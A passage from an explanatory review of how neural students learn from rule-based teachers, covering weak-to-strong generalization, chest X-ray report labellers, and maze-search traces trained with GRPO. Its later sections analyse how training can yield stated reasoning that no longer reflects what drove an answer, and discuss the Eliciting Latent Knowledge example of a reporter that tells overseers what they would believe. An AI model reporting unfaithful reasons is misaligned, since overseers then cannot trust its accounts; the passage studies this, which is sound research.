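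$$\text{student's error}\;\le\; d+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,n$$

The theorem applies when α is below one half and the student fits the program's labels reasonably well. Without expansion, the best guarantee is that the student's error is at most d + α. Expansion can lower this bound below α, which guarantees that the student makes fewer errors than the program. If n is negligible, this happens when d is less than 1.5cα.

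Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. Their student was a simple linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pre-trained network that converts text into lists of numbers reflecting its meaning. To estimate expansion, they had language models generate paraphrases with or without the two words. They left n out of their calculations.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
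| Program's error, α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with the program, d | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Limit from Theorem 4.1 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Limit from the tighter version in the appendix | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

For negative reviews, the theorem limits the student's error to 0.12 + 0.11 × (1 − 1.272), or about 0.09. That is below the program's 0.11, so the student must have corrected some errors. For positive reviews, the limit is 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 0.746), or about 0.37, which is above the program's 0.33 and so doesn't guarantee an improvement. With the same level of disagreement, expansion would have had to exceed about 0.88 to guarantee one.

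The paper describes the student's errors in the table as the worst of five training runs. On average, the student was wrong about 4.5% of the negative reviews and 30.9% of the positive ones. The table's 4% error on negative reviews can't be the worst of runs that average 4.5%, so one figure must be mislabelled. Either way, the student was clearly more accurate than the program on negative reviews. On positive reviews, the student averaged two percentage points more accurate than the program, which is well within the variation between runs.

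The table also allows a rough estimate of the correction rate, the share of the program's errors that the student gets right. With only two labels, a student that disagrees with the program when the program is wrong must be right. If the errors in each column come from the same run, the student corrected about 86% of the program's mistakes on negative reviews and got about 3% of its correct labels wrong. On positive reviews, it corrected about 41% of the mistakes but got about 23% of the correct labels wrong. Out of every hundred positive reviews, it corrected about 14 errors and introduced about 16. Someone comparing only overall accuracy would conclude that this student had learned nothing beyond the program's rules, even though it corrected a large share of the program's errors.

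Coverage expansion was more striking. The program labelled only 6% of the reviews, yet the student correctly classified 85.8% of the negative and 74.9% of the positive reviews on which the program abstained. The student's accuracy on the whole test set was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of student trained on true labels.

The choice of student mattered a great deal. A classifier that received only word counts, with no information about meaning, reproduced the program's labels exactly. It called all the remaining reviews negative and was correct about half the time.

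This is one experiment with a very simple rule, and measuring expansion requires the true labels, so the theorem is better for explaining a correction than for predicting one. It still suggests which of the rules' errors a student will inherit. A student can easily correct errors scattered among correctly labelled neighbours. MYCIN's advice on cholera would be much harder to correct, because the patients most similar to one with cholera also have cholera, and MYCIN makes the same mistake with all of them.

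### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this problem, they fine-tuned strong pre-trained models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. They called this weak-to-strong generalization, the term Lang and colleagues use in their title. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) recount in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* that GPT-4, trained by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on some tasks.

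The usual measure is performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model when trained on true labels. A value of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its weak teacher, and a value of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

PGR has a serious weakness as a measure of what a student does with a rule system's errors, because it doesn't show which errors the student corrects. Suppose the rules are right on 80% of inputs, with half of their errors scattered and half in one blind spot, and the ceiling is 100%. A student that corrects all the scattered errors and none in the blind spot reaches 90%, for a PGR of 0.5. A student that corrects half of each kind gets the same score. Telling the two apart requires gold labels from inside the blind spot, as in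 the evaluation of CheXpert++, a network trained to imitate the CheXpert labeller.

### What the student already knows

A student can correct a rule only if it has another source of information, which for language models is mainly pre-training, the earlier training on large amounts of general text. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a simple model in which the right answer depends on an easy feature specific to the task and a hard one useful for many tasks. The teacher can supply only the easy feature, which the student learns from the teacher's labels. The student already has the hard feature from pre-training. They also proved that a student can outperform its teacher just because its training penalises extreme weights more appropriately, but this is less relevant here because hand-written rules have no such weights.

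In the film example, the student learns from the word "horrible" which distinction matters, and it already knows many other ways of expressing dislike from pre-training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes this to examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. A review might contain "horrible" and also describe leaving the cinema early. The rule labels the review because of the word, and the student can then learn from that label what leaving early implies. Adding such examples barely changed the weak model but greatly improved the student.

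In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how pre-training affects a student's ability to outperform its teacher. They trained hundreds of saved versions of two language models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, from different points in pre-training, on a smaller teacher model's judgements about which responses were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia's 154, did not beat their teacher. Later versions did, and then the improvement levelled off. Students also tended to do better if a simple linear classifier could read the right answer from their internal activity before they were trained on the teacher's judgements.

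Their mathematical model suggests that progress stops because the limit on the student's final error includes a term proportional to the square of the teacher's systematic bias, which more training doesn't remove. The model is simplified, and the experiments on language models covered only one type of task. But the result fits the account of random and systematic error, in which noise can average out but bias remains.

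Better pre-training doesn't protect a student from every misleading pattern. A spurious correlation is a link that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer, such as the link between cows and grass in photographs. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers trained on data with few exceptions to such a link. The outcome depended on how common the exceptions were in the teacher's training data compared with the data it labelled for the student. In their theory, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

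Suppose exceptions make up 40% of the teacher's training data, 10% of the data it labels for the student, and 50% of the test. In the simplest case, where teacher and student represent the misleading feature in unrelated ways, this part of the error is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 for the teacher and (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09 for the student. It is nine times as large for the student, which can cancel the student's other advantages. If exceptions made up 40% of both training sets, this part of the student's error would be zero.

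Experiments on four image datasets broadly agreed with the theory. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, giving the student more balanced data reduced its gain over the teacher. These teachers were trained networks, so the formula doesn't apply directly to hand-written rules, which have no training set. But people usually write rules with particular cases in mind, so using rules written for one hospital's notes to label another hospital's could create a similar mismatch.

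### Whether a strong enough student learns the errors too

The training objective doesn't reward a student for disagreeing with its teacher, so we would expect a student with enough capacity, data and training time to learn all the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.

Several theoretical results support this worry. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analysed a teacher and a student that are both linear models of the same size. The student trains until it fits the teacher's labels exactly. It learns too little from few labels and reproduces the teacher's noise when given too many, so under many conditions it outperforms the teacher only with an intermediate number of labels. They cite a 2025 study of distillation by Busbridge and colleagues as evidence that language models show the same pattern. But they found that extra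 labels help when a larger student's size is the limiting factor.

Training time has a similar effect. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) studied a small neural network with a linear teacher. They found that, when data are abundant, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training but may lose some of the benefit if training continues. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, well-initialised students quickly beat the teacher, then slowly returned towards its level of error.

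These models are simplified, but rule systems tend to create the conditions under which the models predict that a student will copy its teacher's errors. A program can label as many examples as needed at almost no cost, and its mistakes are often simpler than those of a neural teacher. A large language model can easily learn to look for words such as "incredible" and "horrible", but a small neural network's errors may be harder to imitate because they can depend on thousands of weights.

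The SentenceBERT student in the film experiment couldn't fit the program's labels perfectly, because it could adjust only a linear classifier on top of a fixed representation. It disagreed with the program on 12% of the negative reviews and 29% of the positive ones. A large model with all its weights fine-tuned on the same labels could probably fit the program far more closely, and would then correct fewer of the program's mistakes.

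### When the teacher also supplies reasoning

The students above learned from labels alone, but Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained strong models on solutions to mathematics problems written by much weaker ones. The teachers were small language models already trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The researchers compared training on all of a teacher's solutions, only those with correct final answers, and only those with incorrect ones. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

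| Student and teacher | Before training | Incorrect only | All | Correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1.5 | 30.71% | 43.77% | 45.57% | 50.76% |
| 14 and 7 | 35.91% | 50.28% | 50.02% | 53.18% |
| 32 and 14 | 38.92% | 55.94% | 58.73% | 59.83% |

Even solutions that ended in the wrong answer improved the students considerably. The paper's text states that these solutions worked better than the full set for the smallest student, but its figures show that they worked worse. Correct solutions worked best for all three students.

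Yuan and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters more than the correctness of the answer. In one of their examples, the teacher's solution is sensible but contains a numerical mistake, and the student keeps the structure and gets the numbers right. This is encouraging, but an arithmetic slip is close to a random error. It affects one step of a long solution, and other solutions contain correct versions of that kind of step. By contrast, when a rule system is wrong because it lacks a variable, the same faulty step appears in every trace where that variable matters.

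Some of the improvement may also have little to do with reasoning. Before training, the smallest student scored 14.14% on the science benchmark GPQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. It was probably failing to produce usable answers, and even incorrect solutions could teach it the expected format.

Very crude teachers could make a student worse. On the MATH benchmark, the smallest student scored 60.2% before training, 52.0% after training on all the solutions of a teacher with half a billion weights, and 69.2% after training on only that teacher's correct solutions. The teacher scored 32.2%. Yang, Ma and Liu likewise found that training on all of a weak model's solutions worked poorly for complex reasoning. Given a problem in which John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, one of their weak models left out the doubling, a mistake that a rule with no way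 to represent "twice" would make every time.

The harmful case also shows that measures of recovered performance can give credit to a student that got worse. Yuan and colleagues use a version of PGR whose ceiling is the same student trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 80.2% on MATH. The student whose accuracy fell to 52.0% still gets (52.0 − 32.2) / (80.2 − 32.2), or 41%, because the formula measures improvement over the teacher's score, not over the student's own earlier score. Their best-known result, a recovery of about 94%, is more convincing because that student improved from 60.2% to 79.0%. But it learned only from solutions with correct answers, which requires knowing the answers beforehand.

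### A hypothesis about traces that name the rule

Unlike these solutions, a rule system's trace identifies the exact rule that produced the answer. This suggests the hypothesis that a student learns systematic errors more easily from such traces than from bare labels.

The rules label the review that calls a film "an incredible burden" as positive because it contains the word "incredible". A student that sees only the label isn't shown that one word determined it. It can memorise the review as an exception or keep treating it like its negative paraphrases. A trace would give the reason: "'Incredible' appears once and 'horrible' does not appear, so the review is positive." The student can easily learn to count the words and derive the label from the counts. Once it has written different counts for two paraphrases, it can easily give them opposite labels, so their similarity no longer helps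 correct the error.

The trace would increase Theorem 4.1's n, the share of reviews on which the student treats some neighbours differently. For negative reviews, the theorem multiplies n by 0.22/0.78, or about 0.28. With the other figures unchanged, the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement once n exceeds about 7%. The trace could also reduce coverage expansion, because a student that has learned to reason only by counting two words can't write anything useful about a review that contains neither.

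The driving experiment by Gao and colleagues gives the hypothesis some support, since writing out the planner's calculations helped students copy its decisions. However, the researchers did not measure errors in blind spots separately. The results for incorrect mathematical solutions suggest the opposite, but those teachers made varied mistakes rather than following a fixed rule.

One argument against the hypothesis is that traces might preserve the student's broader knowledge. A bare label that contradicts this knowledge may distort the student's idea of a positive review, whereas a trace shows that the label came from a word count. The student might then learn the count as a separate procedure. Its broader knowledge would still help only if something prompted the student to use it when answering.

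A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same rule decisions, one with bare labels and one with traces, and compare how often each corrects the rules' errors on gold-labelled cases from the blind spots. If the hypothesis is right, the copy trained on traces will correct fewer errors, and the difference will be largest where mislabelled cases have many correctly labelled neighbours. The two copies should differ little on isolated errors like MYCIN's advice on cholera, because even the copy trained on bare labels would have few correctly labelled neighbours to learn from.

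## Measuring which blind spots the student has inherited

A student that agrees with its teacher 99% of the time may have corrected most of the teacher's errors or very few, depending on how many the teacher made. To find out, an evaluator needs gold labels and has to check the student separately on the inputs where the rules fail.

### Splitting the test set

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw test inputs at random from the kind of material the student will work on, and leave out any that appeared in training.
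2. Ask experts for gold labels without showing them what the rules or the student answered.
3. Run the rules and sort the inputs into those they get right, those they get wrong and those on which they are silent.
4. Run the student on all three groups and compute the rates below.
5. Sort the rules' errors by cause, such as a missed negation or a missing word, and compute the rates again for each cause.

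Write h(x) for the rules' output, f(x) for the student's answer and g(x) for the gold label. Let R be the inputs the rules get right and W the inputs they get wrong. Then

$$\text{correction rate}=\frac{|\{x\in W: f(x)=g(x)\}|}{|W|}\qquad \text{inheritance rate}=\frac{|\{x\in W: f(x)=h(x)\}|}{|W|}$$

$$\text{breakage rate}=\frac{|\{x\in R: f(x)\neq g(x)\}|}{|R|}$$

The correction and inheritance rates don't have to add up to one, because the student can replace the rule system's wrong answer with a different wrong answer. On inputs where the rule system gives no answer, there is nothing to correct or inherit, so the evaluator reports only the student's accuracy.

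Breakage matters because right answers usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose the rules are wrong on 10% of the inputs they label. A student that corrects half of those errors gains five percentage points of accuracy, but it loses that whole gain if it also breaks 5.6% of the answers that were right.

A random sample contains few rule errors. If the rules are wrong 3% of the time, a thousand gold labels will include about 30 errors, and a correction rate of 50% measured on 30 cases has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Labeling extra inputs from suspected blind spots, then weighting each group by its share of real inputs, takes fewer labels than enlarging the random sample. A second expert should also check the cases in W, because an input that the rules and the student both got right will look like an inherited error if the first expert mislabeled it.

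Many evaluators save time by asking an expert to judge only the inputs on which the student and the rules disagree, which are few when the student is a close copy. But when the student repeats one of the rules' mistakes, the two agree, and the expert never sees the case. Evaluators can then count the errors the student fixed and the errors it introduced, but not the ones it kept, so they can't calculate the fraction of the rules' errors that the student corrected.

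Disagreements do set a limit on that rate. If the student and the rules differ on a share d of all labels, and the rules are wrong on a share e, then

$$\text{correction rate}\le \frac{d}{e}$$

because every correction is also a disagreement. The more closely a student matches its rules, the fewer of their errors it can have corrected.

### A close copy

CheXpert is a rule-based program that reads radiologists' reports on chest X-rays. For each of 14 categories, such as fracture or pneumonia, it searches the text for words on a hand-made list, then applies rules about grammar to decide whether the report affirms the finding, denies it or is uncertain. If it finds none of the words, it outputs "no mention". It has no separate output for abstaining, so a finding it missed gets the same label as one the radiologist never mentioned.

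This program was the usual source of labels for large X-ray collections when McDermott, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Chexpert++*, trained a neural network to reproduce its output. They wanted a faster version that also gave probabilities. The student, also called CheXpert++, learned from about 600,000 sentences. Radiologists reuse stock sentences, so many test sentences also appeared in training. On the 29,166 that didn't, the student matched the rules on 99.81% of labels.

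A clinician then judged about 500 of the disagreements without knowing which system had produced which label. The right-hand column below shows each share multiplied by the overall disagreement rate of 0.19%.

| Clinician's verdict | Share of sampled disagreements | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Student's label better | 60% | 0.11% |
| Rules' label better | 27% | 0.05% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 0.02% |

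The student never saw a gold label, yet where it disagreed with the rules, the clinician preferred its answer more than twice as often as theirs. McDermott and colleagues concluded that the student tends to correct its teacher's errors. This is true where the two disagree, but they rarely do, and the student fixes only 0.11% of all labels. If we assume the rules are wrong on 3% of labels, the student corrects about 4% of their errors (0.11/3) and about 96% remain. In nearly all of those, the student repeats the rules' wrong answer. If the rules were wrong on only 1% of labels, about 89% of their errors would remain, and if they were wrong on 10%, about 99% would.

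The sample included at most 46 disagreements per category, so it under-represents "No Finding", where disagreements were most common. Weighting the categories to correct for this lowers the 60% only to about 57%.

The 99.81% match is less impressive than it looks, because most labels are "no mention". A sentence about the heart normally contains nothing about fractures, and any reasonable student will label it correctly for fractures. A program that always output the most common label in each category would match CheXpert about 91% of the time. *Med-AR* (2026) reports a similar problem in comparing labels from different language models. About 98% of the report-label pairs were shared negatives, so simple percentage agreement would have greatly overstated how well the models agreed.

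The student still matches the rules closely when the easy cases are removed. Outside "No Finding", the rules gave something other than the most common label about 7% of the time. Even if every disagreement fell within that 7%, the student would match the rules on about 98% of those cases.

McDermott and colleagues also collected gold labels for 540 sentences, choosing ten for each label that CheXpert could give in each category. The senior annotator judged the rules right on 71.6% of them and the student right on 72.0%, a difference of about two sentences. The rules' error rate is so high here because they had found a mention in about three-quarters of the sampled sentences, and such sentences are much rarer in real reports. If all the errors fell on such sentences, the rules would be wrong on about 38% of them, or a little under 3% of all labels. That makes the assumed 3% plausible, but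 the check is rough because the two annotators agreed only 78.2% of the time and some of the "errors" are disputable.

The network was capable of better answers. The senior annotator spent about three hours labelling the 1,086 sentences for which the student's predictions were least certain, and brief training on them raised its accuracy to 79.1%. However, the same person had labelled the test sentences, and the improvement was much smaller when measured against the other annotator's labels, so part of the gain probably came from the student learning the senior annotator's labelling habits.

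### Corrected, broken and inherited

A concurrent project gives a better idea of which errors a student keeps. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained one network only on CheXpert's labels for whole reports and compared it with the rules on 687 reports labelled by radiologists. The student had an F1 score of 0.755 and the rules 0.743, a difference well within the margin of error. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true findings a system catches with the share of its reported findings that are true.

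Each report had 14 labels, 9,618 in all, and the student got only eight more right than the rules did. It got 30 more of the negative and uncertain labels right, but 22 fewer of the positive ones. These are net figures, so they may hide many more labels that the student corrected or got newly wrong, as overall accuracy did for the positive film reviews.

The researchers' examples, drawn from two sets of labelled reports, include all three outcomes:

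| Words in the report | Rules' label | Student's label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cariomegaly" (a misspelling of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart) | No mention | Positive | Corrected |
| "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" | Fracture: positive | Negative | Corrected |
| "mild cardiomegaly" | Positive | Uncertain | Broken |
| "Heart is mildly enlarged" | No mention | No mention | Inherited |
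| "pneumonia is completely resolved" | Positive | Positive | Inherited |
| "Interval removal of PICC lines" (tubes placed in a vein) | Support devices: positive | Positive | Inherited |

The cases the student corrected closely resemble many that the rules label properly, since reports are full of correctly spelled "cardiomegaly" and of findings introduced by "no evidence of". The inherited cases look more like systematic gaps in the rules. CheXpert's word list contains "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart" alone, so it misses this way of describing an enlarged heart. It also doesn't treat "removal" as cancelling what follows. This fits the earlier account of why students keep systematic errors, but Smit and colleagues picked the examples by hand, so the examples can't show how often either kind occurs.

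Further training on radiologists' labels corrected all three of the inherited errors. The final model, CheXbert, started from a network pre-trained on medical text. It learned first from the rules' labels, then from about a thousand reports labelled by radiologists, along with paraphrases made by translating those reports into German and back. On the 687 reports, it got 131 more labels right than the rules did, and its F1 of 0.798 was close to a radiologist's 0.805.

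### When the gold labels share the blind spot

By that test, CheXbert did almost as well as a human reader. But these labels are mainly used to train networks to interpret X-rays, and for that purpose a label should describe the image. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, compared the output of three labellers with what radiologists saw in the X-rays from 500 studies. The table gives F1 scores, using whichever treatment of "uncertain" worked better for CheXpert and CheXbert.

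| | CheXpert (rules) | CheXbert | VisualCheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

CheXbert's advantage over the rules disappears when the labels are compared with the images. It had learned to read reports better, but the reports leave things out. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) found that even a radiologist who labelled the reports scored only 0.49 to 0.58 against the images, depending on how uncertain cases were treated. In intensive care, for instance, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. They also write "decreased" fluid when comparing a scan with an earlier one, although someone who sees only the new image may find no fluid. The labellers read only the report's summary,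 so they miss anything that appears only in the detailed findings.

The largest failure involves the cardiomediastinum, the heart together with the structures around it. An enlarged heart normally counts as an enlarged cardiomediastinum too, but a report rarely adds the broader term when it mentions the heart. CheXpert then outputs "no mention", which users convert to "negative".

VisualCheXbert reads the same text but learned from a different teacher, an image network that processed the corresponding X-rays. Its last stage, a logistic regression, converts its outputs for all 14 categories into a yes or no for each. The researchers fitted this stage to the radiologists' image labels, predicting each case from a fit to all the others.

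Much of the improvement came from that last stage. When Jain and colleagues applied the same kind of regression to the rules' own outputs, the weighted score rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and the score for enlarged cardiomediastinum rose from 0.20 to 0.67. Without the regression, VisualCheXbert's text network reached 0.65. So the rules had already extracted most of the useful facts, and the error was in what users concluded from them. That error is much easier to fix than a missing variable, but no one could have found it using gold labels taken from the reports.

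The error can also pass to another generation of students. The comparison of the three labellers included image networks trained on each set of labels and scored by how often they ranked an affected patient above an unaffected one, where guessing gives 0.5. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, a network trained on CheXpert's labels with "uncertain" counted as positive scored 0.30, so it usually ranked the unaffected patient higher. The score was 0.69 with "uncertain" counted as negative and 0.85 with VisualCheXbert's labels.

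Gold labels should therefore come from a source with access to information the rules might lack. For testing a program that sorts reports, an expert who reads the reports is enough. But if the program's labels will train a network to interpret X-rays, the expert has to look at the X-rays.

### Report labelling in 2025 and 2026

Labelling has since moved towards language models. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes the move from rules to CheXbert and then to generative models. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes how some teams use a large model to teach a small one. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) fine-tunes models of up to three billion weights that also identify the passage supporting each label. The newer systems are not always much better than the older ones. In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling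 in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, Abdullah and Kim (2025) found that a small fine-tuned language model did better than CheXpert and about as well as CheXbert.

The old rules still matter because their labels remain attached to public datasets. *ChexFract* (2025) calls CheXpert's labels the standard reference for MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, although they miss many fractures that radiologists clearly described. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from the CheXpert collection, and rejected the assigned label in roughly 40% to 50% of cases. The paper traces many of the rejected labels to errors in reading the report, including missed negations.

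Relabelling with a language model can reduce such errors, but it doesn't produce gold labels. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) cautions that agreement between its two automatic labellers doesn't establish that the labels are clinically correct, partly because one was instructed to follow the other's conventions.

Reviewing only the cases where two sets of labels disagree can make one set look far more accurate than the other, even when their overall accuracy is similar. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, compared the existing labels in a public chest CT dataset with labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The two sets agreed on 96.4% of labels. Radiologists also labeled 100 random reports in full. Measured against the radiologists' labels, the existing labels had an average F1 of 93.8% and GPT-5.4's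 had 95.1%. But in 97 sampled disagreements where only one set was right, radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 72. Yamagishi and colleagues warn against using the disagreements to estimate overall accuracy.

In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) also checked cases that a rule system had accepted. They used rules to extract 14 facts from each of 2,923 reports about blood clots in the lungs. Their program flagged 769 entries as invalid because the text didn't fit the permitted answers, and 146 as missing. The rules alone had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.98 for the best language models and 0.99 for a combination that called a model only for invalid entries.

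That last figure is uncertain because the researchers treated the rules' output as correct for every entry the rules had accepted. To check this, they compared 400 accepted entries with labels that radiologists had recorded independently. They found one difference, and it was the radiologist's mistake. When a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, or 0.75% here. The 40,007 accepted entries could therefore still contain about 300 undetected errors. The comparison would also miss any error that the radiologist and the rules shared.

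### Inheritance in a driving student

The closest evidence about a student that learned written reasoning from rules comes from the driving experiment by Gao and colleagues, who also trained versions of their model on the detailed traces of one planner at a time. The table shows results with three cameras.

| Planner that supplied the training data | Miss rate | Average error over three seconds |
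|---|---|---|
| IDM-MOBIL (lane changes) | 30.16% | 3.60 m |
| IDM (following the car ahead) | 10.21% | 0.41 m |
| PDM-Closed (scoring candidate trajectories) | 8.47% | 0.40 m |
| One chosen at random for each scene | 6.27% | 0.28 m |
| The best one for each type of scenario | 6.40% | 0.26 m |

Gao and colleagues attribute the poor result for the lane-change planner to its limited ability to handle turns, intersections and many traffic controls. This is consistent with their statement that the model inherits its teachers' limits.

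This interpretation is reasonable, but the test doesn't measure inheritance. Its targets were again planners' own trajectories, and the researchers don't specify which planner supplied them for the students trained on a single planner. If they tested each student against its own teacher's trajectories, a perfect copy of a bad planner would have had no error, and 30.16% would mean that the student had failed to copy its teacher. If they tested every student against the trajectories of the planner chosen for each scenario, which fits their explanation better, the figure shows how far the student departed from that planner. Either way, the test treats its target planner as always right, so it can't yield a correction rate.

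Another complication is that the lane-change student's errors in scenes its teacher couldn't handle may come from a lack of examples, since the researchers had filtered out failed runs. The mixed datasets would have filled many of these gaps, because one planner can succeed in a scene where another fails. That may be why choosing a planner at random produced about the same miss rate as choosing one carefully.

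A proper test would use outcomes as gold labels. The researchers already ran each planner in the simulator, so they know which scenes each one failed. They could have the student drive the scenes its teacher failed. The correction rate would be how often the student finishes safely, and the inheritance rate would be how often it fails in the same way as its teacher. The breakage rate would be how often the student fails scenes that its teacher completed safely.

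## How answers can improve while the stated reasons stay crude

A student that corrects many of its teacher's errors may still give the teacher's reasons. Suppose a student of the small rule about chemicals and diseases gives the right answer, False, for "No study has found that magnesium causes quadriplegia". The correction rate is the same whether its trace mentions the negation or exactly repeats the rule's reasons, that "causes" stands between the two names and the chemical comes first.

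### The argument, step by step

The case for expecting crude reasons beside better answers has four steps:

1. Training rewards the student for writing the rules' traces, even in the rules' blind spots.
2. Something else makes its answers better than the rules' answers. This could be knowledge from pre-training, gold labels or an outcome reward, which is a reinforcement-learning signal that depends only on the final answer.
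3. The network can reach the better answer from the input, without relying on the trace alone.
4. Nothing in training then forces the trace to change when the answer does.

Step 1 holds whenever engineers fine-tune a student on the rules' traces. Suppose a developer takes the rule's trace for the negated sentence and replaces its last line ("so the output is True") with the gold label False. The loss on this example is lowest when the student writes the rule's trace and then answers False. If the student instead wrote a sentence about the negation half the time, the loss on the trace would rise by about 0.69. The loss on the answer wouldn't fall, because the student already answers correctly, so training would penalise the student for giving the better reason.

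The film-review and X-ray students showed that step 2 is possible, but neither wrote any reasoning, so we can't tell from them what would have happened to it.

Step 3 holds because the answer depends on the input as well as the trace, as shown earlier in the loss formula. In the developer's example, training even teaches the student to override the trace, because the label that comes after the rule's reasoning is not the one the reasoning supports.

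This step is weaker when the answer depends on a long calculation. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and a written trace lets it store intermediate results. In the driving experiment by Gao and colleagues, the trace contained the speeds that determined the trajectory, and a student that ignored them would have had to work everything out from the images. We should therefore expect the gap between answers and stated reasons mainly in short decisions, such as choosing a label or a drug.

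Step 4 depends on how the answers improve. Fine-tuning on the rules' traces holds the student's reasons in place, but an outcome reward doesn't. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the student makes several attempts at each problem. Training then raises the probability of every token in the attempts that scored above the group's average, including the tokens of the trace. Let Q(x, r) be the chance of a right answer to input x after trace r, and b(x) the average of that chance over the student's traces. Leaving out some details of the algorithm, the average push on the trace is

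$$\mathbb E_{r}\big[\,(Q(x,r)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r\mid x)\,\big]$$

where the last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make trace r more likely. If the answer doesn't depend on the trace, Q equals b for every trace and the whole expression is zero. Training then does nothing to improve the trace and nothing to preserve it. The trace may stay as imitation left it, or it may drift, since the same weights produce the answer and are still changing. If the answer does depend on the trace, training favours whatever traces tend to come before right answers, whether or not their steps are valid.

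### Reporting what the supervisor would say

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, described a closely related problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might tamper with a camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The system's internal state may reflect the tampering, but its owners see only the video. They want to train a reporter, a component that reads the internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

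The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they believe they know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the system's internal state represents about the diamond. The other works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong, and in those cases the owners can't supply the correct answer.

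When a neural network learns from a rule system, the rule program takes the place of the human supervisor in the vault example. The student network's trace can report what affected its answer, or it can reproduce what the rules would have written about that input. Training favors imitation more here than in the vault example, where honest and imitating reporters fit the training data equally well, because a student fine-tuned on the rules' traces fits them better by imitating the rules. A program that matches a few words is also far easier to imitate than a person.

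The vault is a thought experiment, so it can't tell us how often real networks behave this way.

### Mazes with a search that can be checked

The most exact measurements come from Valmeekam and colleagues, who chose a task in which a program can check every step of a trace. Each problem is a grid of 30 by 30 cells with walls, a start and a goal, and the answer is a path between them. The teacher is A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell n that it discovers, A* adds the number of steps taken so far, g, to an estimate of the steps remaining, h:

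$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

Here h is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance. The algorithm always explores the cell with the lowest total cost next, which guarantees a shortest path on these grids. The trace has one entry for each cell the search discovers ("create") and one for each cell it explores ("close"). Each entry gives the cell's coordinates and both costs.

The checker replays the student's trace from the beginning, keeping its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejects the trace if an entry is malformed, enters a wall or closes a cell that the search never opened. It also rejects the trace if the search leads to a different path from the one the student gives. The test is strict because a trace can run to thousands of tokens and a single error makes it invalid.

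The students had about 380 million weights, which started at random values with no pre-training. One learned from 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops. Another learned from 500,000 cave-like grids with randomly placed walls, which can have loops. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a version of each on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the search trace of a different maze. They then trained all four students with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 10,000 more mazes.

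The table gives results on 1,000 new mazes of the kind each student had trained on. A plan counts as correct if it reaches the goal legally, even if it isn't the shortest.

| Training mazes and traces | Correct plans before reinforcement learning | Valid traces among them | Correct plans after | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, own traces | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
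| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Cave-like, own traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
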